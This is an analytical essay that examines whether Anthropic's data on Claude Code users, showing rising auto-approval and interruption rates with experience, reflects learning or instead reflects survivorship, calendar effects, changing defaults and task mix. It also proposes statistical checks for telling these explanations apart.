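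In Sarkar's 2025 study of Cursor users, developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) accepted agent-written code at a rate about 6% higher, according to RDEL's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* For example, if the average developer accepted half of the agent's changes, a developer with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%. The association persisted after controls for role, sector and seniority.

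Cursor notes that junior developers, by contrast, were more likely to accept code from Tab, its autocomplete feature. The trade publication LeadDev reports that senior developers were also more likely to ask the agent to plan or interpret code before writing any.

Sarkar found a difference by programming experience, but Choudhuri and colleagues found no significant difference in the Microsoft survey. Both can be right because they measured different things. Sarkar's result concerns accepting a change after seeing it, which is ordinary code review, where long experience should help. The Microsoft survey asked how far developers would let AI act before they looked, and only that question resembles auto-approval.

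### Delegation and interruption compared

Researchers outside Anthropic have partly reproduced the finding that people delegate more as they gain experience. In the Microsoft survey, developers who rated themselves more experienced with AI said they would accept more autonomy. However, the survey covered only stated preferences and self-rated experience with AI tools of any kind. None of the outside studies has tracked developers' actual approval settings from their first sessions to their hundredth.

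None of the other datasets has reproduced the rise in interruptions, mostly because no one has tested for it. SWE-chat is the only one with a comparable interruption rate, and its researchers have not split that rate by experience. Its overall rate is close to Anthropic's rate for new users, which neither supports nor refutes the idea that experienced users interrupt far more. The evidence for the rise therefore still comes only from Anthropic's data. Even if SWE-chat showed the same rise, its sessions come largely from Claude Code, so the result could confirm Anthropic's measurements of its own users without showing that people who use Codex or Cursor behave the same way.

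## Could the pattern come from who keeps using the tool?

The right-hand end of Anthropic's curves includes only some of the people at the left. Everyone who opened an account after the cut-off date contributed a first session, but far fewer contributed a 750th. If those who went on to run hundreds of sessions were already more willing to let the agent act alone when they started, auto-approval would become more common as the number of sessions rose, even if none of them changed their habits.

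This effect is called survivorship. A group's average changes because some members leave, while the rest stay the same. When the slowest members of a running club quit over the winter, the club's average pace improves although nobody runs faster.

People can be missing from the right-hand side of the charts because they stopped using Claude Code, or because they used it too infrequently to reach several hundred sessions before the data end.

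### An example in which nobody changes

This example uses made-up numbers. Suppose Claude Code had two types of user and nobody ever switched type. Cautious users run 10% of their sessions on full auto-approve and interrupt 3% of turns. Hands-off users run 50% of their sessions that way and interrupt 11% of turns. Of 1,000 new accounts, 750 belong to cautious users and 250 to hands-off users. The averages for newcomers are then

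The pattern could come from who keeps using the tool, even if no individual developer changes their habits. Suppose one group of developers accounts for 75% of new users' sessions and turns, uses full auto-approve in 10% of sessions, and interrupts 3% of turns. A second group accounts for the other 25%, uses full auto-approve in 50% of sessions, and interrupts 11% of turns. Together, new users would use full auto-approve in 20% of sessions (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50%) and interrupt 5% of turns (0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 11%). If developers in the first group were more likely to stop using the tool, both averages would rise among those who remained.

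Now suppose that 30 of the cautious users and 90 of the hands-off users reach 750 sessions. Hands-off users make up three-quarters of these 120 people, so the averages become

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%, and
0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 11% = 9%.

These figures match the ones Anthropic published for new and experienced users, even though nobody in the example has learned anything. The match requires 36% of hands-off users but only 4% of cautious users to reach 750 sessions, a ninefold difference. A smaller difference would produce a smaller rise.

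| Hands-off users' chance of reaching 750 sessions, relative to cautious users | Hands-off share of those who reach it | Sessions on full auto-approve | Turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 times | 40% | 26% | 6.2% |
| 3 times | 50% | 30% | 7% |
| 9 times | 75% | 40% | 9% |

A threefold difference would account for half of each rise, so selection could matter a great deal without being the whole explanation.

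The figure of nine also depends on how much the two types differ. If cautious users never auto-approved and hands-off users always did, hands-off users would make up 20% of newcomers and 40% of experienced users, and they would need to be only about 2.7 times as likely as cautious users to keep using the tool that long. The gap in interruptions would have to be much wider, with cautious users interrupting 1% of turns and hands-off users 21%. These match the rates calculated earlier for sessions with and without permission prompts, because the arithmetic is the same. The published averages are equally consistent with individual users switching to auto-approve and with hands-off users being more likely to keep using the tool.

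The curve's steady slope doesn't rule out this explanation either, because the average would rise just as gradually if cautious users stopped using the tool a few at a time.

### Who stops using coding agents

Too few people leave to explain much of the rise on their own. According to Jellyfish's *2025 AI Metrics in Review*, 81% of engineers who started using Claude Code in early April 2025 were still using it 20 weeks later, about as long as the period Anthropic's curves cover. Suppose the users in the example left at that overall rate and all the leavers were cautious. About 75% of the cautious users would remain, so the hands-off share would grow only from 25% to 31%. Auto-approval would rise from 20% to about 22%, and interruptions from 5% to about 5.5%.

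Jellyfish's figure comes from engineers at companies that buy its analytics, and people who pay for Claude Code themselves may stop using it sooner. Some developers also return to a tool after leaving it. Retention for GitHub Copilot and Cursor fell in the first weeks and then recovered, and both tools kept 89% of their new users over the same 20 weeks.

Staying with a tool doesn't show that someone uses it well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research organisation METR, found that AI tools slowed developers down on average, but 69% of them kept using Cursor after the trial. Some developers told the researchers that working with AI felt like less effort. Even if the people who reach session 750 are those who liked the tool most, they may not be the best at supervising it.

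The best evidence on who keeps using the tool comes from a Microsoft study. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined which of the company's engineers tried Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, and which kept using it, defined as using it on at least five of the first fourteen days. Engineers who had submitted the most code before the rollout were the most likely to stay. Those who had submitted two or more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a week had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had submitted none. For example, if half of the engineers who had submitted none stayed, about 57% of the busiest group would have.

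Seniority had little effect on whether engineers kept using the agent, and years at the company had no significant effect. Engineers who had already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new agent, but their odds of keeping it were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who hadn't. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar alternative to go back to. The lower odds fit poorly with the selection explanation, because developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy in the Microsoft survey described earlier, while here the engineers with more AI experience were slightly more likely to stop using the agent.

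The Copilot study is limited evidence about Claude Code's curves, because two weeks is short compared with the five months the curves cover, and the researchers didn't look at approval settings. But the largest difference they found in the odds of staying, between engineers with many close colleagues using the tool and engineers with none, was 66%, far less than a factor of nine.

Some people stop using an agent for reasons unrelated to how they supervise it. Shortly after the period that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, Microsoft announced internally that it would end Claude Code licences for most of its engineers and move them to Copilot CLI. *GHAgentCI* (2026) found similar decisions among projects that run coding agents in their automated build and test pipelines. About 44% of the repositories dropped their agents within a year, and related projects often did so together. For example,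 the software company Pulumi removed the Copilot setup from 33 of its repositories at once. If an organisation withdraws a tool from everybody, cautious and hands-off users leave in equal proportion, so the average among the remaining users stays the same.

Developers who leave one agent also usually move to another. In its survey of May to July 2026, JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly. In the same survey, 42% of people who mainly used Codex had agents write over 80% of their code, compared with 32% of those who mainly used Claude Code. JetBrains suggests that Codex may be attracting more advanced users who want better value for money. If heavy delegators were moving from Claude Code to Codex, the auto-approve rate among Claude Code's remaining experienced users would fall, and this selection would make the effect of experience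 look smaller than it is.

The evidence on beginners points the other way. In its later report on 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic looked at sessions that had run into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who keep failing may well stop using the tool, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the users who abandoned a session came back.

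Surveys can't fill this gap because they usually reach people who still use the tools. All respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues were active users, and half used agents every day.

### Five sessions a day

Differences in how quickly people accumulate sessions could produce much more selection than departures do. Someone who opened an account in late September and had run 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its study had averaged about five a day, including weekends and the December holidays. Someone who worked only on weekdays would have needed about seven a day, and someone who signed up on 1 December would have needed more than nine. These figures are minimums, since Anthropic must have stopped collecting data some time before it published.

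These heavy users may have differed from the rest on their first day. Someone building a new product alone may want an agent that runs freely and have five months of full-time work for it, while someone maintaining a bank's payment system may need it twice a week and never want it to act unchecked. The two could end up at opposite ends of the chart without either changing their habits.

The heaviest users also generally signed up early, because later arrivals had too little time to accumulate so many sessions. According to Anthropic, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The new users on the left of the chart therefore include many people who joined that winter, almost none of whom could have appeared on the right. If they were more cautious than the people who joined in the autumn, that difference would also make the curve rise.

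Some people use coding tools far more than others. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter item on Cursor's usage data, that the median user generated about 700 lines of code a week, and a user at the 90th percentile close to 9,000. These figures count lines of code rather than sessions, but with a gap that large, the heaviest users could well be unusual in other ways.

Auto-approval may make sessions accumulate faster. Developers who turn off approval prompts can leave the agent working and open a second session, instead of staying with the first to approve each command. Cursor's heaviest users, as described earlier, were far more likely than typical users to start an agent while another was running. If auto-approval does speed this up, people would reach 750 sessions partly because they auto-approve, even if running more sessions also leads them to auto-approve more.

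A modest difference in pace can produce a large gap by the end. Going from 10 sessions to 750 takes just over six doublings. If hands-off users were about 1.4 times as likely as cautious users to complete each doubling before the data ended, they would be eight or nine times as likely to reach 750 sessions. A difference of that size at each doubling is plausible if turning off the prompts saves a lot of time, although nobody has published the data to check it. It is much more plausible than a ninefold difference in the rate at which people give up on the tool.

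But a high session count doesn't have to mean long hours. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool and that a typical session contains about four turns. Someone who spread 20 hours over 35 sessions a week would spend about 34 minutes on each. Jellyfish Research gives a much shorter median session of one minute, but it may be describing turns, since its figures for the longest sessions and the longest turns are close. At least some of the people at session 750 may therefore work ordinary hours and start a new session for every small job. They would still work differently from the rest, and cutting work into small pieces could make it feel safer to let the agent run.

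### What Anthropic did about selection

Anthropic could have used its records to follow individual accounts, but it describes no such analysis in the main text or footnotes of its February study. Restricting the sample to new accounts doesn't account for people who left or used the tool more slowly, and Anthropic mentions neither group in its footnote on other possible explanations.

Anthropic does use the changing mix of users to explain other results in the same study. The median turn stayed about the same length while the longest turns grew, which Anthropic says is expected when inexperienced users keep arriving. When the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, it suggested that a larger and more diverse group of users might be responsible. The same reasoning applies to the tenure curves. If a wave of new users can hold down the median turn length, it can also hold down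 the left-hand end of the auto-approve curve.

Anthropic was more explicit about selection a month later in *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), part of the Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude across the economy. The company sampled a million conversations from its chat service and API during one week in February, and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

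Long-standing users might bring Claude tasks that it does well. To test this, the researchers compared conversations about the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. With the model, kind of use and country also held constant, it was about 4 points. Anthropic concludes that the results are consistent with people improving through practice and that the controls rule out simple versions of the selection explanation.

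That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the controls apply to conversations, not people. They show that easier tasks don't account for the gap, but they can't show whether people who were poor at phrasing requests gave up in their second month, since those people have no later conversations to compare. Anthropic acknowledges an "inherent survivorship bias" because it doesn't observe people who signed up a year earlier and no longer use Claude. It expects to be able to separate learning from selection more cleanly over time.

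The report also shows how much early and late adopters can differ. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and managing code versions, while those with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores. Anthropic attributes some of the growth in personal use to casual users who signed up around February. Differences like these exist before users have learned anything from using the tool.

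The chat results on delegation don't match the Claude Code curves. Long-standing chat users were less likely to hand Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth, and more likely to work through it in several rounds. This surprised Anthropic, which had suggested a year earlier that experienced users might automate more. The comparison is loose, because chat has no commands to approve, and asking for several drafts is not the same as stopping an agent. Still, longer experience with Claude doesn't lead to more delegation everywhere. Either the habit depends on the tool, or selection works differently among chat users and programmers.

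### How to tell learning from selection

Anthropic could tell the explanations apart using records it already has. The table shows the expected result of each check if only the mix of users had changed, as in the two-type example, and the expected result if everybody had started out alike and learned at the same rate.

| Check | Only the mix changes | Users learn |
|---|---|---|
| First sessions of people who later reach 750 | Already 40% auto-approved, with 9% of turns interrupted | About 20% and 5%, like everyone else |
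| The same people from session 1 to session 750 | Both rates stay level | Both rates rise |
| The curve, reweighted for people who are missing | Level at 20% and 5% | Rises to 40% and 9% |
| People at the same session count who got there at different speeds | The faster ones auto-approve and interrupt more | Speed makes little difference |

The simplest check is to plot the habits of only the accounts that reached 750 sessions, starting from their first session. Nobody can drop out of this group, so any rise must come from people changing.

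A regression can use everyone's records instead of only the heaviest users'. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used one to study engineers' output, and a version for auto-approval would look like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = αᵢ + τ_w + β log₂(s)

Here p is the probability that user i runs session number s, in calendar week w, on full auto-approve. The term αᵢ is a baseline for each user that absorbs whatever is constant about them, such as temperament and line of work. The term τ_w is a baseline for each week that absorbs changes affecting everyone at once, such as a new model. The coefficient β is the change in a user's log-odds of auto-approving each time their session count doubles. If the mix of users were all that changed, β would be zero. People who always or never auto-approve add nothing to the estimate of β, because their behaviour doesn't vary.

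Murphy-Hill and colleagues showed that company records are good enough for this kind of comparison. They found that engineers merged about 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. Differences between users and non-users cannot distort that result, because each engineer is compared only with themselves.

The method doesn't remove influences that change over time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that the weeks of heaviest use may also have contained lighter tasks. Similarly, moving to a new project in November may lead a developer to run more sessions and auto-approve more of them. The estimate also describes change only among developers who kept using the tool, and those who stopped might never have changed in the same way.

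There is some evidence that individuals change. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study that combined developers' logs with a survey and interviews, 61.3% of survey participants said they relied on AI tools more than when they first adopted them, and 14.5% said less. Relying on a tool isn't the same as letting it run without approval, and people remember their own habits imperfectly. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe the extreme version of the selection explanation, in which nobody changes.

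Comparing the early sessions of people who stayed and people who left needs less data. In the two-type example, the 120 people who later reach 750 sessions would auto-approve 40% of their first sessions and interrupt 9% of turns. The other 880 would auto-approve about 17% and interrupt about 4.5%. If experience caused the pattern instead, the two groups would look the same in their early sessions.

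*Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026) applied the same idea to questionnaires and found that students who gave more negative answers in their first round were less likely to complete a second. The later rounds alone would therefore have shown a more cheerful group, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the students' mood. Students who joined late also had fewer chances to take part again, just as winter sign-ups in Anthropic's data had less time to accumulate sessions. A fair comparison would have to use only accounts opened early enough to have had time to reach 750 sessions.

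The comparison must also cover the habit being studied. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) surveyed 27 developers at an Italian software company about generative AI and reached 17 of them again six months later. The remaining group was similar to the original one in age, gender and experience. That is reassuring, but a group can stay similar in these ways while losing most of its sceptics.

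Some users may have wanted an agent that ran freely from the first day but took a while to find the setting, so their early sessions can be misleading about their preferences. Checking when people switch would help, since many switches within the first few days would suggest that users already wanted the setting.

Reweighting, the third row of the table, gives extra weight to users who resemble those who are missing. An analyst uses records of each user's earlier behaviour to estimate their chance of getting as far as they did, then weights the user by the inverse of that chance. In the example, a cautious user had a 4% chance of reaching 750 sessions, so each of the 30 who did would count as 25 people. A hands-off user had a 36% chance, so each of the 90 who did would count as about 2.8. The weighted group then contains 750 cautious and 250 hands-off users again, and the averages return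 to 20% and 5%.

Real records don't label users by type, so the weights would have to rely on signs such as how often a person refused prompts, how many of their sessions failed and how quickly they were using the tool. If people left for reasons the records don't capture, the weights would be wrong. The weights also become unstable when few people remain. In the example, the 30 cautious users who remain would supply three-quarters of the total weight, so the curve could move noticeably if a few of them changed their settings.

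## Could new models and new defaults explain the change?

Following the same accounts from their first session would keep developers who quit from distorting the curves, but the models and the program would still change between a developer's 10th session and the 750th. Such changes are period effects, meaning they reach all users at a given date. If a new model made everyone more willing to let the agent run, auto-approval would rise between sessions 10 and 750 even among people who had learned nothing from practice.

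### Experience and the calendar

Even the earliest users in Anthropic's tenure charts would have needed more than seven sessions a day to reach 750 before the end of 2025. Most sessions at the right-hand end of the charts must therefore date from early 2026, while those at the left-hand end come from every month of the study.

For any one user, experience and the calendar are tied together exactly:

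date of a session = sign-up date + time since sign-up

Any two of time since sign-up, calendar month and sign-up month determine the third, so no analysis can vary one while holding the other two constant. Suppose auto-approval rises by e points for each month since sign-up, by p points for each calendar month, and by c points for each month later that a person joined. The data would look the same if the three numbers were e + k, p − k and c + k, for any k. For example, a rise of five points a month could come entirely from experience, or entirely from the calendar if each month's sign-ups were five points more cautious than the last.

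Comparing sign-up groups at the same session count helps, provided the groups contain similar people. For example, two groups might each run five sessions a day, one joining at the start of October and the other at the start of December. The table shows their auto-approve rates in two invented cases. In the first, everyone's rate is 20% in early October and rises by five points each calendar month. In the second, everyone starts at 20% and gains five points for each month of use.

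| | Only the date matters | Only experience matters |
|---|---|---|
| October sign-ups, session 10 | 20% | 20% |
| October sign-ups, session 300 | 30% | 30% |
| December sign-ups, session 10 | 30% | 20% |
| December sign-ups, session 300 | 40% | 30% |

The October group looks the same under both explanations, so only the December group's data can distinguish them. Sudden changes would be even better evidence, because they don't require the groups to be alike. If a new model pushed up auto-approval in a single week, the jump would appear 300 sessions later in the October group's history than in the December group's, which learning wouldn't produce. Anthropic reports neither comparison in the main text or footnotes of its February study.

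Even so, the published figures limit how much of the change the date alone can explain. The user base doubled early in 2026, so many newcomers ran their first sessions in the same weeks that experienced users ran their latest. Suppose half of the newcomers' sessions fell in the winter, and that the rate of full auto-approval depended only on the date and had reached 40% by then. Newcomers could then average 20% only if nobody used full auto-approve in the autumn, which is very hard to believe.

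A partial calendar effect is much more plausible, but it would add only about half its size to the gap between newcomers and experienced users. If it raised everyone's rate by 10 points between autumn and winter, the newcomers' average would rise by 5 points and the experienced users' by 10, which would explain 5 of the 20 points between them.

Better models may have partly hidden the rise in interruptions, because they give people fewer reasons to step in. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If outside users had the same experience, the rise from 5% to 9% of turns understates how much other factors increased their interruptions. But the staff were also gaining practice over those months, and interventions per session are a different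 measure from interruptions per turn.

### Does smooth growth point to trust?

Anthropic's main evidence about the role of new models is turn length, or how long the agent works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th barely moved.

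Turn length grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended purely on what models can do, turn length would have jumped at each launch. It suggests that heavy users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product was improving. It also concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

The argument works against the claim that capability explains everything and that all of it arrives on launch day. It is much weaker as evidence for trust, because a new model can produce a smooth curve if people take it up gradually. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 25 minutes with the old model and more than 45 with the new one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the chance of a turn exceeding t minutes falls with the square of t. When a share f of all turns runs on the new model, the 99.9th percentile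 is

t = √((1 − f) × 25² + f × 45²)

This gives about 31 minutes when a quarter of turns have moved over, 36 at half and 41 at three-quarters. If users switched steadily over ten weeks, the chart would climb steadily for ten weeks, even though the new capability arrived on one day. The chart's seven-day rolling average would only spread a jump over a week, which matters little across three months.

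Frequent product updates have the same effect. A copy of the release notes kept by the website Claude Fast lists new versions of Claude Code on 14, 15 and 16 October 2025. The 16 October version began moving shell commands that ran too long to the background instead of killing them. That could lengthen turns, since the agent no longer loses the work, or shorten them, if the agent stops while the command is still running. Dozens of small changes like this would look like a steady climb even if each took effect immediately.

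The growth wasn't entirely smooth either. Turn length fell somewhat after mid-January, and the newsletter Latent Space, reading a chart, described a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Anthropic's text mentions only the fall. If the newsletter's reading is right, turn length did jump at a model launch, contrary to the argument that there were no such jumps.

Besides the influx of new users, Anthropic suggests the end of the holidays as a reason for the fall. People may have brought hobby projects to Claude Code over the break and gone back to narrower tasks at work. If so, the early January peak was partly seasonal, and the growth between ordinary weeks in October and January was smaller than the rise from 25 to 45 minutes.

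The stability of the shorter turns slightly favours Anthropic's reading. A better model reaches everyone who switches to it, whereas a change in habits among a few heavy users would show up only in the longest turns. But a better model may make no difference to a 45-second request and matter only for tasks that were too long for the old one.

Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy. Anthropic says a faster mode of Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so the same unsupervised work can take much less time. An update described in Claude Code Cheat Sheet's *Mantle for Bedrock, smarter defaults, and cleaner hooks* also raised the default effort level, which governs how much work the model puts into a response, from medium to high for several groups of customers. Either change could alter turn length without any change in how much developers trust the agent.

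The work itself was also changing. In its later report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25%. That shift, whatever caused it, could have made turns longer. The turn-length chart also combines all interactive use regardless of tenure, so it can't show that experienced users ran the longest turns.

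### Why a comparison group matters

A study of code review shows how easily a general trend can be mistaken for an effect of using agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after coding agents began contributing there. It tested whether developers become complacent, putting in less effort and checking less carefully once an automated system does part of the work.

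Reviews did become faster, less detailed and more permissive. On its own, this would look like complacency. But Awan also had a control group of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group:

effect of agents = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

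For example, if average review time fell from ten hours to seven in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero. A before-and-after study of the first group alone would have attributed the whole three-hour drop to agents.

Some changes remained after the subtraction. Descriptions of proposed code changes grew 76.8% longer after agents arrived, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. Coding effort stayed about the same.

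However, the control group may also have used AI. A developer can use Cursor on their own machine without leaving a trace in the repository, and if many did, the subtraction would remove part of the agents' effect. Awan also compared periods before and after adoption rather than a tenth session with a five-hundredth, and reviewing code is a different habit from approving commands. The tenure curves lack a comparison group like Awan's, so a trend among all Claude Code users would be mixed in with whatever people learned.

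### Auto mode becomes the default

A change in the permission default can't explain the curves, because Manual mode was the default throughout the study period. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier-based mode on 24 March, almost five weeks after the study came out. Anthropic then widened access in steps before making that mode the default.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
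|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode appears as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 18–22 May | It reaches the Pro plan |
| 1–5 June | It reaches customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds |
| 10 July | It becomes generally available |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | It becomes the default for interactive sessions on third-party providers or with usage reporting turned off |
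| 28 September | It becomes the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
| Late October | It starts to become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

The October step thus extended the default beyond Claude Code, which had finished the change a month earlier. Anthropic's release notes up to 10 November record no return to manual approval for interactive sessions, and in late November *Choose a permission mode* still listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode. Non-interactive runs, which developers launch from scripts, start in Manual mode from version 2.1.302, but Anthropic's tenure curves never included them.

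The default has exceptions. People who had saved a different starting mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations set up for American health-privacy rules and on models that auto mode doesn't support, including Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A developer who moves from one of these models to a newer one may therefore get a new permission mode at the same time, so a comparison of old and new models would partly compare manual approval with automatic approval.

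Claude Code also encourages users still in Manual mode to leave it. Since late August, its prompts for shell commands have included an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. When a user approves a plan, one option starts the work in auto mode. These options can increase automatic approval even if users don't trust the agent more.

A new user may now start without seeing a routine permission prompt, so nobody can measure the rise in full auto-approve use from 20% to over 40% in the same way again. If auto mode counts as full auto-approve, the curve would start close to 100%. If only bypass mode counts, the curve would show how many users give up the classifier's checks rather than their own. A more useful measure would be how many users switch back to Manual mode, and whether they do so more or less often as their session counts grow.

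The new default makes it possible to test whether removing the prompts raises interruptions by itself. If the prompts explained the whole change, then by the earlier arithmetic users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns when the agent never asks for approval. Newcomers who start in auto mode should then interrupt far more than 5% of turns from their first week. The test is imperfect because the classifier now stops some actions that users would have stopped themselves.

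The staggered dates also provide a comparison group. From 14 August until late September, newcomers on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, while those on Enterprise plans started in Manual mode unless their administrators had opted in. Anthropic could compare how each group's newcomers behaved before and after 14 August, as Awan did with repositories. The comparison would have to end by 21 September, because on the 22nd Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and moved Pro and Team Standard users from Sonnet to Opus by default. The final step, on 28 September, when auto mode became the default everywhere, would not work for such a comparison because Sonnet 5.5 came out the same day.

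## Does more interruption mean closer monitoring?

Even if the same developers interrupt Claude Code more as they gain experience, and neither departing users nor new models explain the increase, they may not be watching the agent more closely. They would also interrupt more if they saw fewer permission prompts, if the agent worked for longer at a stretch, or if they gave it harder tasks. These changes require no extra attention, and together they could account for most of the rise from 5% of turns to about 9%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring.

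### Fewer permission prompts

When users turn off approval prompts, interruption becomes their main way to object while the agent works. By the earlier arithmetic, this explains the whole rise in interruptions only if users interrupt about 21% of turns on full auto-approve and about 1% of other turns. The share of sessions on full auto-approve is 20 percentage points higher for experienced users than for newcomers. If the same is true of turns, each percentage point of difference between the two interruption rates adds a fifth of a point to the rise, so a four-point rise requires a 20-point difference.

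A smaller gap explains part of the rise. In each row of the table, newcomers still interrupt 5% of turns overall.

| Turns interrupted with prompts on | Turns interrupted on full auto-approve | Experienced users' average | Part of the rise explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | None |
| 4% | 9% | 6% | A quarter |
| 3% | 13% | 7% | Half |
| 1% | 21% | 9% | All |

The last row is unlikely. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. A permission prompt doesn't help with an agent that hangs, so users presumably stop it about as often with prompts as without. If newcomers interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, these cases alone make up about 0.9% of their turns (17% of 5%), which would leave almost none of the 1% for other interruptions.

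The estimate also depends on how many turns each kind of session contains. If auto-approved sessions have half as many turns as others, the required interruption rates become about 31% in auto-approved sessions and 2% in sessions with prompts. If they have twice as many, no pair of rates works, because the rate in sessions with prompts would have to be negative.

The public SWE-chat logs allow a rough check because they run into September 2026, some weeks after auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. If turning off prompts raised the interruption rate from 1% to 21%, moving a quarter of the logged sessions to auto mode would have added five points to an average of 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues found the rate fairly stable over the whole period. This doesn't support a gap of twenty points, but the check is weak because many of these developers may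 have turned off prompts long before August, and because auto mode's classifier now blocks some actions that a user would have stopped.

All of this assumes that refusing a prompt doesn't count as an interruption, which Anthropic's study doesn't specify. In Anthropic's logs for Cowork, rejections and aborts have separate labels, but in the SWE-chat logs, some interruptions were probably refused plans. Handing over a plan made up only about 0.1% of all tool calls but was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

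If Anthropic did count refusals as interruptions, fewer prompts would lower the interruption rate instead of raising it. If users refused a prompt in 2% of the turns in sessions with prompts, cutting those sessions from 80% to 60% of the total would lower the average by 0.4 percentage points. Other causes would then have to explain more of the rise.

### Longer turns

The longer an agent works, the more time the user has to stop it. Suppose the user has the same chance h of stopping the agent in every minute, however long it has been running. The chance of an interruption in a turn lasting t minutes is then

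P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

For P to rise from 5% to 9% while h stays the same, turns must become ln 0.91 / ln 0.95 ≈ 1.84 times as long. If newcomers' turns all lasted 45 seconds, experienced users' turns would need to last about 83 seconds. P could therefore rise this much without anyone watching more closely.

Anthropic hasn't published turn length by tenure, so nobody outside the company can check whether experienced users' turns are that much longer. The median for all users has stayed stable, but the influx of new users could have hidden a change. The very longest turns have grown, but they make up only one turn in 1,000, so interrupting all of them would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall interruption rate.

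What people ask for can change the length of a turn by about the required amount. Baumann and colleagues found that turns averaged 6.3 minutes when users asked the agent to write or change code and 3.5 minutes when they asked it to explain or test code, a factor of 1.8. Users also interrupted more often when the agent was writing code. But to get the full effect, newcomers would have to ask only for explanations and tests, and experienced users only for new code. A realistic shift would lengthen turns much less.

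The assumption that users are equally likely to interrupt in every minute of a turn is also too simple. If users stop 5% of 45-second turns, their chance of interrupting is about 6.6% a minute, and at that rate they would stop 95% of 45-minute jobs before the agent finished. Few people would keep starting jobs they nearly always cut short, so users must interrupt long turns much less often per minute. Experienced users' turns would therefore have to be more than 1.84 times as long as new users' for length alone to explain the rise in interruptions.

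Turn length doesn't have to explain the whole rise. If the missing prompts explain half of it, taking the interruption rate from 5% to 7%, then turns 1.3 times as long would take it to 9% (ln 0.91 / ln 0.93 ≈ 1.3). Both effects are plausible at these sizes, and neither involves closer monitoring.

Anthropic could test this by publishing interruptions per minute of agent work for users at each level of tenure. If experienced users' turns are more than 1.84 times as long as newcomers', experienced users interrupt less often per minute, even though they interrupt more often per turn.

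### Harder tasks

Anthropic sorted 500,000 interactive sessions by how complex Claude judged the user's goal to be, then counted the user's interruptions and the agent's clarification questions. Both became more common as goals became more complex. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic reports that interruptions rose more slowly, but gives no matching figure for them in the text.

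Experienced users who take on harder work would therefore interrupt more, but the effect is probably small. Suppose users interrupt turns on hard tasks twice as often as turns on easy ones, which is a generous guess if the agent's questions rose faster. Suppose also that hard tasks make up 20% of newcomers' turns and 40% of experienced users' turns. If users interrupt a share r of easy turns, newcomers interrupt 1.2r overall and experienced users 1.4r, so a 5% rate for newcomers implies about 5.8% for experienced users. For that rate to reach 9%, newcomers would have to do almost only easy tasks and experienced users almost only hard ones.

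This effect overlaps with that of longer turns, since harder tasks usually keep the agent working longer, so the two effects can't simply be added together.

The agent's questions matter because they stop the work even when nobody is watching. When Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for these stops, the most common was offering the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before acting (11%), which works much like a permission prompt.

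On complex tasks, the agent itself accounts for a growing share of stops. Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the number of stops counted.

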